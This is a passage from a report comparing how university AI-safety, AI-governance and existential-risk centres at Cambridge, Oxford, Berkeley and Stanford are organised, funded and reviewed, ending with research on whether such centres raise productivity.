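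The money to replace it will probably come from several places. Fees from the two master's courses in AI ethics could pay for some of the teaching staff. The university may be paying for others itself, since some have ordinary lecturers' job titles. There are also project grants. In the summer of 2026 the Institute announced new projects called AI for Social Good and Digital Ojar. In September its website still listed all three centres.

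None of these is a close substitute. Project grants mostly pay for the people who do the project, and an administrator who has kept a centre running for ten years is often the hardest person to fund. The merged Institute helps because the School already has to staff one office for all three centres, and the Leverhulme Centre can use it. The 2023 merger may have been partly preparation for this situation, though the university presented it as a response to new technology.

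A merger also makes the three centres' finances harder to separate. If the Leverhulme Centre's income falls while the other two do well, the co-directors will have to decide whether the others should subsidise it. The existential-risk centre could be at a disadvantage in that discussion, because co-directors Cave and Korhonen each lead one of the other centres, while its own leader, Amadae, is not a co-director.

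### What a department would have

Cambridge has tried to make another interdisciplinary institute more secure, the Bennett Institute for Public Policy, which studied subjects such as productivity and regional inequality. In the *Report of the General Board on the establishment of a Department* (*Cambridge University Reporter*, 2024), the board proposed replacing the institute from 1 August 2025 with a Department of Public Policy, known as the Bennett School of Public Policy, within the Faculty of Human, Social and Political Science.

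Under the new rules, the General Board would appoint the head for five years on the recommendation of the faculty's board, and could reappoint them for another five. The regulations make the head responsible for teaching, research and managing resources. By contrast, the directorship at the existential-risk centre lasts one year, and the terms of the Institute's co-directors are not public. The annex also raises one class of seats on the faculty's board to five, the same as the new number of departments, so the head would probably get a seat there too.

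The department would also have had established academics from its first day. The board planned to move four from the Department of Politics and International Studies, including two professors, and said all four supported the plan. The institute's own staff would have transferred too. They supervised doctoral students who belonged to the politics department. The new department would have developed its own PhD, and those students could have moved to it.

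The Peter Bennett Foundation gave £10m, the same amount as the Leverhulme grant, to support an endowment, and the university promised matching investment. If the whole £10m went into the fund and its managers spent 4% a year, it would provide £400,000 annually, enough for about seven junior researchers. The Leverhulme grant provided two and a half times as much each year, but only for ten years. The endowment would take 25 years to pay out as much as the grant, and its capital would still be intact.

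| | Institute for Technology and Humanity | Proposed Department of Public Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to | School of Arts and Humanities | Faculty of Human, Social and Political Science |
| Own regulations | Apparently none | Yes |
| Leadership | Two co-directors, terms not public | Head, for five years at a time |
| Long-term money | Leverhulme grant, ending about now | Endowment, including a £10m gift |
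| Doctoral students | Yes, in human-inspired AI | Planned |

The fund's rules let its managers carry a vacant post's unspent salary forward to later years and use it for extra lectureships or fellowships. This would have been useful in Oxford. A hiring freeze would still cause difficulty, but the department would not lose the money. The fund's two managers from outside the department could still overrule its head on how to spend it.

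A department would still be subject to a faculty's oversight. The faculty's board would recommend the department's head and approve the members of its executive committee and advisory board. A director who had chafed at a board of professors, as Ó hÉigeartaigh did, would find the same kind of people in charge, with formal powers. Because the arrangement would be in the university's rules, a new dean or a difficult budget could not quietly undo it.

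The Institute for Technology and Humanity would also be hard to place in a single faculty. Public policy fitted easily alongside politics, and several of the new department's academics were already in that faculty. But the Institute has a centre that builds AI systems, one that studies their ethics, and one that studies risks such as volcanoes and nuclear war. Philosophy might accept the ethicists, and Korhonen already has a chair in languages, but a faculty that took all 53 people would face much the same problem as Oxford's philosophers did.

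## Running part of the work outside the university

An institute that fits badly in its faculty can look for a better host, but the search may fail, as the Future of Humanity Institute's talks with Physics did. Some groups have changed only who pays their staff and holds their money. The Future of Humanity Institute's largest team did this by leaving Oxford in 2021. Other groups stayed in their universities and asked an outside charity to do the hiring and buying that university administrators did slowly or not at all.

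### The Centre for the Governance of AI leaves Oxford

Allan Dafoe joined the Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI. In 2018 the program became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which also succeeded a research group at Yale. Dafoe was an associate professor at Oxford.

GovAI and Sandberg give different accounts of why it left Oxford. In its announcement, GovAI explained that Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI company. The university said that he could not hold both appointments, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his Oxford one. GovAI had already been considering becoming a nonprofit, because administrative overheads would be much lower and most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. Sandberg does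 not mention the DeepMind job. He writes that the team left to escape restrictions that the Philosophy Faculty's administrators had imposed.

Both accounts could be true. The job offer explains why GovAI left in 2021, and the restrictions would help to explain why its staff did not look for another Oxford academic to lead it. GovAI also had a reason to be tactful, since it hoped that five people from the institute would work with it, which required the university's approval, whereas Sandberg was writing after the institute had closed. If the university refused the dual appointment under a general policy, being in a different faculty would have made no difference.

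### From one host to another

GovAI was legally part of another charity for more than three years, although it called itself an independent nonprofit. When it relaunched, it thanked the Centre for Effective Altruism, later renamed Effective Ventures Foundation, for "temporary fiscal sponsorship". Under fiscal sponsorship, a charity takes on a project as part of itself, holds the project's money and is responsible for its staff and contracts. GovAI did not finish moving to its own legal entity until 15 November 2024, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025).

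GovAI had therefore swapped one host for another. The new host's work was running projects like GovAI, which made it easier to work with, at least in principle. Its trustees left daily operations to a director of operations and the head of each project, and in early 2023 they set out who could decide what in a formal scheme of delegation. Oxford's faculty never seems to have given the Future of Humanity Institute anything similar.

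But Effective Ventures was also a less stable host than Oxford. The charity listed risks including bad publicity from a Charity Commission inquiry and the insolvency of Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation. In June 2024, while GovAI was still part of it, the charity had £43.3m in total funds, but its free reserves were £1.3m in deficit. It also wrote £8.6m off the value of Wytham Abbey, a property it had bought in 2022 and used for events. GovAI had nothing to do with Wytham Abbey, but both belonged to the same legal entity.

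In November 2023 the trustees decided to turn all their projects into independent organisations, and they expect to wind the charity down. GovAI had about a year to arrange its exit and kept working throughout. Around the time of the trustees' decision, the Future of Humanity Institute's staff learned that the faculty would not renew their contracts. An outside host can also stop hosting, but this one wanted its projects to survive, and that probably mattered most.

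### Money and staff, before and after

GovAI's budget at Oxford is not public. Much of it presumably came from the institute's own grants, and small sums came through other channels. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI* records a 2021 grant of about $17,000 made through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity.

By July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, GovAI had received nearly $3m from Open Philanthropy. Two smaller funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds, had given it more than $600,000 and $170,000 respectively. Some of this funding may date from its years at Oxford. Even so, GovAI clearly had no trouble raising money while the institute it had left could not freely raise or spend any.

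The relaunched organisation had a core team of ten, including Dafoe, who became its president and advised it from DeepMind. It also listed 18 affiliates and was advertising for a chief of staff and research fellows. GovAI was the institute's largest team when it left, but nobody seems to have published its size at the time, so it is unclear whether it shrank or grew.

GovAI could now appoint senior people from other disciplines without finding a university department to take them. Anton Korinek led its work on the economics of AI, and Robert Trager, who now co-directs the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, led its strategic modelling. One of GovAI's organisers expected most of its collaborators to have jobs elsewhere. The Global Priorities Institute had done much the same with economists on leave, but it still needed the faculty to employ its own staff.

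### What GovAI gave up and what it kept

A nonprofit cannot award doctorates or appoint anyone to a university post. A GovAI researcher can advise a doctoral student informally, but the student needs a university and a supervisor there. GovAI's own training consists of fellowships of about three months, run twice a year for people starting out in the field. The fellowships are a good way to find recruits, but they do not lead to a degree.

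The effect of losing the Oxford name is harder to measure. GovAI reports that its researchers have published in *Science* and *International Organization*, a leading international relations journal, and that its alumni work in governments and at the main AI companies. Some of those successes date from its time at Oxford, and a group that was unknown when it left its university might have fared worse.

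Leaving Oxford also freed GovAI from a rule that may have been good for it, the university's refusal to let Dafoe combine his post there with a job at DeepMind. When GovAI announced the move, a commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that a DeepMind employee would be helping to lead an organisation that studied the regulation of AI companies. The organiser replied that people with a clear conflict would stand aside from the relevant decisions, and that GovAI wanted a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia. GovAI later published a conflict-of-interest policy. These measures are reasonable, but Oxford's rule had dealt with the problem more simply.

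GovAI separated from the institute gradually. Its offices were in the same building, and Toby Ord, a researcher at the institute, joined its advisory board. GovAI's acting director, Ben Garfinkel, was still a research fellow at the institute and head of its AI governance team, so the Philosophy Faculty presumably still employed him. He leads GovAI today.

GovAI's departure hurt the people who stayed behind. The institute lost its largest team during a hiring freeze, when it could not easily replace them, and became a smaller and less useful part of the university. Ough found that the remaining staff were reluctant to follow, and they may have been right to hesitate. GovAI had a new leader ready, funders who wanted to support it, and a subject that was becoming fashionable. It is hard to imagine as many donors competing to fund research on the physical limits of advanced civilisations.

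### How the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative works

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity separate from the University of California, gives free services and support to research groups that stay in their universities. Andrew Critch founded it in 2017 and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

If a professor needs a software engineer for three months, the usual route is to ask the department to open a post or approve a contractor, wait while it follows its rules, and charge the cost to a grant. BERI, a charity, can instead hire and pay the engineer itself. The money need not enter a university account, so the department has no post to approve and no payment to process. BERI lists equipment, software, food, a ride-hailing account for travel, and experts hired to support research among its common purchases.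 Even small purchases can cause friction within a university, as when the Future of Humanity Institute annoyed its faculty over a SIM card.

The people BERI hires work for BERI. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $705,000 over two years for BERI's work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. Part of the money paid machine-learning researchers, whom BERI had hired itself, for a year, according to the funder's description copied in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*. Interns at the same centre get stipends, and a later grant of $1.05m over two years was for those stipends, software and computing, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*.

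BERI started with the Berkeley centre, and Open Philanthropy gave it $150,000 to help it take on other groups. In its mission statement, *Mission* (2021), BERI named the existential-risk centres at Oxford and Cambridge among its collaborators. It has also worked with groups at Stanford and MIT, and in 2021 it funded a project on existential risks from AI at Teesside University. BERI takes on new groups on a trial basis at first.

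Some of the grants are small. Through BERI, Open Philanthropy gave $59,400 for a Berkeley laboratory led by Anca Dragan and $35,000 for research at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. If a university charged 25% on top of direct costs, a $35,000 grant would leave only $28,000 for research. The Oxford grant also suggests that an umbrella body with its own payroll can still find an outside charity useful.

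By July 2022 BERI had received about $12m, including over $7m from Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Cambridge centre. BERI has reported giving university groups over $6m in support since 2017. The two figures may cover different periods, and BERI has also received money on behalf of other organisations. Its present budget and staff numbers are unclear. The internship grant, whose amount Open Philanthropy updated in May 2025, is $525,000 a year, less than a tenth of what Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity spends.

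BERI can do little about a group's position in its university, since it cannot open a university post, extend a university contract or give a computer scientist students to supervise. If the university and the group fell out, the people on BERI's payroll would keep their jobs, but they would probably need the university's permission to go on using its offices and computers. The group also depends on BERI's priorities, and BERI relies on a few donors.

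The university found the grant for Jan Kulveit's project to forecast a pandemic worldwide too difficult to accept. BERI hires experts for university groups and worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, so it could perhaps have paid the outside software engineers he wanted. But the project might have been too big for it, and the funder would have had to agree to send the money through BERI.

### The Future of Humanity Foundation

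The Future of Humanity Institute also had its own charity, the Future of Humanity Foundation, which was set up as a company in March 2020 and gained charitable status that November. The Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation* gives its purpose as advancing education, including by supporting the institute and other projects on humanity's long-term prospects. Bostrom chaired the five trustees, who included Tallinn and Tanya Singh, one of the institute's senior operations staff. The foundation could make grants, provide services and sponsor research, so in principle it could have supported the institute in the way BERI supported many institutes.

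The Future of Humanity Foundation did very little. In the year to March 2022 it took in £270,350, almost enough to employ five junior researchers for a year at the earlier estimate of £54,200 each, and spent £72,820. It never filed accounts for later years. Companies House's *Filing history for Future of Humanity Foundation* shows a first notice of compulsory strike-off, the procedure for removing a company that has stopped filing or trading, on 12 March 2024. The company was dissolved on 28 May, six weeks after the institute closed. Two years later the charity was still on the official register, and the Charity Commission's *Governance Future of Humanity Foundation* listed its reports as 850 days overdue.

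The trustees do not seem to have explained what happened. Companies House's *Company Overview for Future of Humanity Foundation* gives 31 December 2023 as the deadline for the next accounts. By then Singh had left the institute and the faculty had decided not to renew its last contracts, so the trustees may have seen little reason to keep a supporting charity going. It is unclear what became of the £197,530 the foundation received but did not spend in its one reported year. The trustees may have spent it later. Under UK law, anything a dissolved company still owns normally passes to the Crown.

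The foundation's purposes were broad enough that it could have continued after the institute closed and paid its former researchers to carry on their work elsewhere. But someone would have had to run it, and the institute had been short of administrators for years.

### Does a second payroll cause trouble?

A host university has good reasons to dislike a second employer. It does not choose that employer's staff, but they work in its building and outsiders may take them for its own. If one of them mistreats a student, the student will complain to the department. The host may also lose overhead income. The university objected to the institute's staff using Gmail, so it would probably have objected to a second employer.

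The Future of Humanity Foundation is the charity most likely to have looked like a way round the rules. Its founders cannot have set it up in response to the freeze on the institute's hiring and fundraising, because the company dates from March 2020 and the freeze began late that year. But it was registered as a charity in November, and a suspicious administrator could easily have concluded that Bostrom, as chair, meant to raise money where the faculty could not stop him. There is no public evidence that the faculty objected to the foundation, and it may have paid it no attention.

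The evidence that outside bodies strain relations is also indirect. Open Philanthropy's request that the vice-chancellor give the institute more autonomy was badly received, but that was pressure from a donor, not a charity employing staff. GovAI's departure may have hurt the institute's standing with the faculty, or the faculty may have been glad to have fewer people to administer. Relations were already poor by then, so any effect of the departure would be difficult to isolate.

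Other cases suggest that outside money is often harmless. The Global Priorities Institute was in the same faculty and received some of its funding through Effective Ventures, yet it kept hiring during the other institute's freeze. However, it mostly used the charity for funding while the faculty employed its researchers, so its case is better evidence about outside funding than about employing staff outside the university.

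BERI's work with the Berkeley centre is better evidence. According to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*, Open Philanthropy made its first grant for this work in July 2017, and it was still adjusting an internship grant nearly eight years later. Berkeley has evidently tolerated the arrangement. It may help that BERI serves many groups, whereas the Oxford foundation was chaired by the institute's own director. But if a university objected, its group would probably have stopped using BERI quietly, and there is no public list of groups that did.

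## Berkeley and Stanford: a computer science group and an institute across schools

The British centres all had hosts in the humanities or social sciences, even when they employed computer scientists. By contrast, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, does technical research under a professor of computer science. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) draws on all seven of the university's schools without belonging to any of them.

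### A professor's group at Berkeley

Stuart Russell started CHAI in 2016. Its mission, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, is to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, holds an endowed chair in engineering and has chaired Berkeley's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (EECS).

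CHAI's *Our People* page, parts of which are at least two years old, lists ten faculty members. Five are computer scientists at Berkeley, and three more are at Cornell and Michigan. The other two, Tania Lombrozo and Tom Griffiths, are psychologists who moved from Berkeley to Princeton. CHAI could keep them as affiliates but could not replace them, because only the psychology department can offer a psychologist a professorship.

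The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley has had less trouble bringing in junior people from other fields. Its research fellows include a political scientist, Brian Judge, and its senior scientist, Jonathan Stray, used to be an editor at the Associated Press. Five of the seven fellows work with Russell, who presumably chose them. It is unclear which Berkeley office runs their appointments, but EECS is the most likely. Russell's assistant works for BERI, the outside charity.

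Most of CHAI's money has come from Open Philanthropy, which also funded the two Oxford institutes that closed. Open Philanthropy made its first grant in August 2016 and renewed it in January 2021 with $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). The renewal, about $2.4m a year, went to the university. By June 2022 Open Philanthropy had given CHAI over $17.1m, and two smaller funders had given about $900,000 between them.

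Open Philanthropy gave the Global Priorities Institute almost the same amount as it gave CHAI, $17.6m, and the Future of Humanity Institute rather more. CHAI seems to have outlasted both, and grant size does not explain why. Its five-year grant should have run out around January 2026, and it is unclear what has replaced it.

### California's rules for research units

The University of California has a formal category for research centres that cross departments, the organized research unit (ORU). According to the university's *Research Units*, an ORU supports interdisciplinary research, raises outside money and trains students, but needs the president's special permission to offer courses for credit.

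Each University of California campus runs its own organized research units (ORUs). According to UC Santa Cruz's *Organized Research Units (ORUs)*, a unit there answers for its administration, budget, space, personnel and scholarship to the chancellor, who heads the campus, or to a dean or vice chancellor acting for the chancellor. Under a policy of the UC Regents, the university's governing board, the chancellor appoints a tenured director, and no unit may continue without periodic review.

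At UC Santa Cruz, a temporary committee reviews each organized research unit at least every five years. After fifteen years, the unit must also justify its continued existence at every review. The campus's *Organized Research Unit (ORU) Review Process* calls these later reviews "sunset reviews". They cover the unit's scientific merit and its fit with campus priorities, so a unit could do excellent research and still fail to justify its existence. Berkeley's procedures may differ in detail, but Santa Cruz adapted its rules from the policy for the whole University of California.

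Closing a unit after a bad review requires the chancellor's approval, and the unit then gets a phase-out period. According to the University of California's *Compendium* (2024), the university stopped reviewing campus decisions about ORUs after simplifying its procedures in 1997–98, so a director who disagreed with the chancellor's decision could not seek a formal review by the president's office.

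Units that span two or more campuses, known as multicampus research units, face stricter rules. They end automatically every five years unless they request a review and pass it, and outside funding alone is not enough reason to continue them. Under these rules, a group like the Future of Humanity Institute, which had a large unspent grant and a poor relationship with its university, could not have relied on the grant to stay open.

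CHAI is probably not an ORU. Neither CHAI nor the university seems to describe it as one publicly, and its current Berkeley faculty all belong to the same department, although a couple also work in a programme on computing and health. The university classes a laboratory as departmental, not as an ORU, if substantially all of its faculty come from one department. A campus may also let a unit that is not an ORU call itself a "center" if the chancellor approves after consulting the Academic Senate, which represents the faculty. The campus may attach conditions, such as regular reviews and an advisory committee.

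CHAI is most likely either a departmental laboratory or one of these less formal centres, so it may never have to justify its existence. If it had been an ORU from the start, it would have had reviews by 2021 and 2026 and would have to make that case in 2031.

### An institute that answers to the vice provost

Stanford calls HAI an independent institute. Under the university's policy *Establishing and Managing Independent Laboratories, Institutes and Centers* (1982, last revised in 2007), such an institute involves faculty from more than one school and reports to the Vice Provost and Dean of Research, a senior officer of the central university. The vice provost, currently David Studdert, provides financial support and appoints the director, who must be a tenured professor.

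Professors who want an independent institute must still get the support of their department chairs and deans first. They then write a proposal that covers the effect on their departments, explains why no existing school could house the work, and sets out what will happen if the outside money does not arrive. The university can later use these answers to help decide whether the institute has outgrown its original plan.

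HAI had well-placed supporters from the start. Its co-founders in 2019 were the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, Chris Manning and James Landay, and the philosopher John Etchemendy, a former Stanford provost. The provost is the university's second most senior officer and controls the creation of faculty posts, so HAI would need approval from the holder of Etchemendy's old job. By contrast, the Future of Humanity Institute had to ask a donor to speak to the vice-chancellor on its behalf.

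Most members of HAI's first advisory council came from technology and investment firms, including Google, Microsoft and Sequoia Capital. Reid Hoffman of the investment firm Greylock Partners chaired it. Li and John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford, now co-chair the council. In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI’s Next Era* (2026), Hennessy said he expects the council to help find money as well as give advice. People from AI companies may be good at that, but HAI also studies how governments should regulate those companies.

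### Grants to other people's departments

HAI spreads much of its money around the university. By its launch it had funded about 55 interdisciplinary teams across all seven schools, HIT Consultant (2019) reported. Its grants had reached $60m by May 2026, and its network included more than 400 scholars, according to Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute* (2026). Divided evenly among those scholars, the grants would come to about $150,000 each over seven years, or $21,000 a year.

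Few professors could run a laboratory on a seed grant. It pays for a pilot project, and the professor then applies elsewhere for more money, much as the Oxford Martin School's programme directors do. But each Oxford programme has one substantial grant and a fixed end, whereas HAI can make many small grants. HAI also pays for graduate fellowships, whose holders remain students of their own departments because independent institutes at Stanford cannot admit students or award degrees.

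HAI's grants and appointments give it supporters across the university. A law professor or radiologist with a HAI grant has a reason to speak up for it in a faculty meeting, and several of its associate directors hold chairs in other fields, including law, radiology and aeronautics. The two closed Oxford institutes gave little to colleagues outside their own circles, apart from the research assistants the Global Priorities Institute provided for Economics. HAI has not had a serious dispute in public, so it is unknown whether its supporters would protect it in one.

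### Appointing its own faculty

Most independent institutes at Stanford cannot appoint faculty. HAI is one of only five, along with institutes for international studies, economic policy, energy and the environment, that can do so. Stanford University's *Appointments, Reappointments and Promotions in the Professoriate* sets out two ranks:

- **Senior fellows** are often professors who keep their main post in a department and hold the fellowship alongside it. An institute may also appoint a senior fellow entirely to itself, for a fixed term or a "continuing term", which has no end date but is not tenure.
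- **Center fellows** have fixed terms, usually tied to a particular research programme and to the money for it.

Both count as members of Stanford's faculty and can lead research grants. HAI can appoint them, but the provost decides whether a post exists and, with an advisory board of professors, reviews each candidate. The provost also reviews HAI's power to appoint at least every ten years and can withdraw it.

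The Future of Humanity Institute struggled to make appointments like Yejin Choi's. Choi, a specialist in language-processing AI, came to Stanford from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Stanford University (2024) listed her as a senior fellow at HAI on a continuing term from September 2024, and Stanford HAI announced that she would also be a professor of computer science and hold a foundation-endowed HAI professorship. HAI could offer her money and a secure post, and computer science gave her colleagues in her own field. At its launch, HAI planned to hire 20 new faculty members, but it is unclear how many it has hired.

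Stanford can end a fellow's continuing term for financial reasons but must give fourteen months' notice. Most of HAI's other staff are not fellows and would not qualify for this notice. The last staff at the Future of Humanity Institute had about half a year between the faculty's decision and the closure.

Some professors distrusted this route into the faculty. In February 2020 Stanford's Faculty Senate voted to let center fellows lead grants and act as the main supervisors of doctoral students. The Stanford Daily's *Faculty Senate gives Academic Council membership to center fellows* (2020) reported that the political scientist Judith Goldstein opposed the change because center fellows might lack the right interests or training to supervise a thesis. Her worry is reasonable, because an institute hires for its own programme, while a student needs a supervisor who will still be there, and still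 interested in the discipline, four years later. But such worries also give departments a way to resist an institute's appointments, even without a formal veto.

### The merger of May 2026

In May 2026 Stanford merged HAI with Stanford Data Science, launched in 2018. The combined institute kept the HAI name, and Landay became its sole director. Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, called the merged institute "the front door for AI at Stanford". Stanford Data Science brought a computing cluster called Marlowe, a fellowship programme for early-career researchers and research centres in fields from astrophysics to neuroscience. Its founding leader, the statistician Emmanuel Candès, became an associate director of HAI, and Li became an adviser on AI to Levin.

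Both organisations were already under the vice provost, so nobody had to negotiate a transfer between schools of the kind that failed at Oxford, from Philosophy to Physics.

The merger also shows that an umbrella body's units last only as long as the central university wants them to. Stanford Data Science had faculty, a successful cluster and its own programme, but it became part of another body within eight years of its launch. Its people seem to have done well from the merger. Guido Imbens, the economist who ran it, helped lead the transition and then returned to teaching and research.

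Landay wants the new HAI to support teams of 20 to 30 people, including research engineers, data scientists and project managers as well as professors and students. If the plan works, HAI could provide inside Stanford some of what BERI provides from outside.

### The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

HAI studies AI in general, from medical uses to the economics of jobs. Stanford's work specifically on existential risk is based at a much smaller body, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which opened in May 2020. SERI grew out of an alliance between a programme in science, technology and society, a security research centre, the university's global health group and local effective altruists, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020).

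SERI is three levels below the vice provost. It is a programme within the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), which is part of the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, an independent institute like HAI. Each level could protect SERI from the one above, or cut it to save money. The Freeman Spogli Institute can appoint its own fellows, so SERI could get a faculty post through it, but there is no public sign that it has.

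SERI at first worked mainly with students. It began by offering undergraduates $7,500 stipends for summer projects, and Open Philanthropy funded 10 to 20 of these, for at most $150,000. Two professors, Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction". By June 2022 SERI had received over $1.5m from Open Philanthropy and $185,000 from two other funders, according to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. CHAI had received about ten times as much.

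SERI is still active. The programme of CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* included sessions on biodefence and the effects of AI on society, with Russell of Berkeley speaking first and Luby giving the closing remarks. SERI's current staff and budget are not public. An initiative that runs a course and a symposium can operate on very little money, since Stanford already pays its professors.

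### Protection, money and reach

If CHAI and EECS were in conflict, Russell would keep his chair and his students, and he could probably continue most of the research. His postdoctoral researchers would be at greater risk, because their contracts depend on grants and on the department processing the paperwork. HAI does not depend on any one school, so the dean of engineering could refuse to share a post with it but could not close it. The serious risk to HAI is that a vice provost or president loses interest, and nobody within Stanford outranks the president. SERI has the least to lose, and its two founding professors do not depend on it for their jobs.

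CHAI's budget is probably the simplest to control, since most of it came in one grant for a programme that Russell designed. HAI has more money, and more people have an interest in how it is spent, including donors, companies, the vice provost and the 400 scholars who want grants. Its endowed directorship and professorships give it some income that does not depend on new grant applications.

HAI reaches across disciplines much more than CHAI or SERI. It can pay a historian to work with a computer scientist without either changing departments, and can occasionally make its own appointments. CHAI has computer scientists at three universities and very few senior people from other fields. SERI reaches several fields through its events and teaching, but does not seem to employ researchers in them.

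### Does a computer scientist need an umbrella body?

Being housed in a single department is probably not a problem for a centre doing technical AI research. Berkeley's EECS department already has professors who can judge a machine learning paper, doctoral students who want to write one, and panels that can recognise a good candidate. The Future of Humanity Institute's computer scientists had none of these in Oxford's Philosophy faculty. CHAI is also a small part of a large department, whereas the Oxford institute outgrew its host. CHAI and its department have not had a public quarrel in ten years, though this may owe as much to Russell's standing as to the placement.

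The arrangement works less well for subjects that EECS does not teach. When the two psychologists left for Princeton, CHAI lost its senior link with Berkeley's psychology department and seems not to have found another. In 2022 Russell became the first director of a separate Berkeley centre, the Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public, where he can pursue the wider questions.

A group like CHAI also depends heavily on one person. When Russell retires, EECS will decide whether to appoint another professor who works on AI safety, and it may prefer someone in robotics or chip design. The other Berkeley professors in CHAI might take over, but they have their own laboratories to run. At Stanford, the vice provost has to find a new director whenever HAI's leaves, but can choose from about 400 affiliated scholars.

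### Are fixed review dates safer than a host's discretion?

| Type of unit | Answers to | Review | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORU, Santa Cruz rules | Chancellor, or a dean or vice chancellor | At least every five years, with a full case for continuing from year 15 | The review is still due |
| Multicampus research unit | University's vice president for research, or a campus vice chancellor | Every five years, plus a sunset review after 15 | The unit ends |
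| Independent institute at Stanford | Vice Provost and Dean of Research | "Periodically", with no set interval | The unit carries on |
| Centre that exists only inside an Oxford faculty | The faculty | None that the university requires | Contracts run out |

A fixed review date forces a university to explain its reasons to a committee. If the Future of Humanity Institute had been an ORU from 2005, its fifteen-year review would have fallen in 2020, the year the hiring freeze began. Reviewers would have had to weigh the institute's research against the trouble it caused, and the faculty would probably have had to explain the freeze to people outside Philosophy. Bostrom would also have had to answer questions about his management while there was still time to change it.

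The committee might equally have recommended closing the institute. In a fifteen-year review, the burden of proof is on the unit, and a small, unconventional institute that the faculty found exhausting would have struggled to show that it fitted the campus's priorities. It might have closed in 2021 instead of 2024, though with a phase-out period and written reasons.

A review every five years also does not stop a host from freezing posts between reviews. If contracts were as short as the Oxford institute's, a group could lose most of its researchers to a freeze that began just after one review and lasted until the next. An ORU's review would protect such a group only if the committee could also examine hiring decisions, or if the staff had longer contracts.

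Stanford's rules give more discretion to the vice provost, who must approve an institute's continuation after a review but can choose when to hold one. This suits an institute with supporters in the president's office. SERI and CHAI have been left alone under similarly loose arrangements, but both cost their hosts little. A fixed review date would most help a centre that is expensive to run and unpopular with its host, if the reviewers come from elsewhere in the university.

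## What studies of university research centres have measured

Oxford, Cambridge, Berkeley and Stanford have only about ten existential-risk and AI-risk centres between them. Each has its own donors and director, so the effect of placement is hard to isolate. Researchers who study universities have used much larger samples, of hundreds of academics or thousands of grant applications. Most of them examined whether centre members publish more, win more grants or work with people from other departments.

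### Do centres make their members productive?

Biancani, Dahlander and colleagues (2018), in *Superstars in the making*, used records of Stanford's faculty from 1993 to 2014. For each year they noted whether a professor had a weak or strong affiliation with an interdisciplinary centre, then counted the professor's publications, grants, inventions, students taught, postdocs advised, awards and media mentions in the following year. They concluded that the centres selected productive people and then increased their activity on a broad range of these measures.

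A made-up example shows why it is hard to separate the two effects:

| | Papers a year, before | Papers a year, after |
|---|---|---|
| Professors who join a centre | 5 | 6 |
| Professors who do not | 3 | 3.5 |

Afterwards the members write 2.5 more papers a year than the others, but they were already writing two more before they joined. Their output rose by one paper a year and the others' rose by half a paper without a centre, so the centre might have caused an increase of half a paper a year. Even this could be too high, since a director will try to recruit people whose projects are about to succeed. Measuring output a year later, as Biancani and colleagues did, shows that membership came first but does not remove this problem.

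In *Participation in university-based research centers*, Sabharwal and Hu (2013) examined the CVs of 402 academics in the learning sciences, a field that combines psychology, education and computer science. Centre members published more on average, but the difference disappeared once they controlled for years since the doctorate, gender, postdoctoral experience, publication quality and the amount of other research output. Senior, tenured academics still seemed to benefit greatly from membership, while junior ones did not.

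Some of those controls may hide a real effect. If a centre helps its members get into better journals, adjusting for journal quality removes part of the centre's effect from the estimate. But the difference between senior and junior staff is still relevant here, because most of the people the Future of Humanity Institute hired were junior.

Other studies disagree about how strong the selection is. *Streams of Thought*, by Rawlings, McFarland and colleagues, traced how 1,007 faculty members drew on each other's publications between 1997 and 2006. The university's divisions became better connected over that time, but "star" researchers led the change. *Encouraging Innovation* (2022) found that faculty who joined interdisciplinary teams and won internal funding at one university were no more or less likely than others to be superstars. An internal grant competition may attract different people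 than a large, well-funded centre does.

The evidence that centres increase collaboration is more consistent than the evidence that they increase output. Sabharwal and Hu cite earlier research in which centre members were 88% less likely than other academics to work alone. They also cite a study of reproductive-health researchers in which centre members had more co-authors but no more publications, and were less successful at winning grants unless they had won them before. *Impacts of an interdisciplinary research center on participant publication and collaboration patterns*, which examines a single American institute for mathematics and biology, reports a significant effect on collaboration but only a moderate effect on publication.

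### Slower work that other people cite more

If a centre gets people from different fields to write together, the papers may take longer. In *Prominent but Less Productive* (2015), a draft of an article published in 2017, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko studied about 32,000 papers by 854 scientists at 52 centres. Industry and the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, jointly supported the centres.

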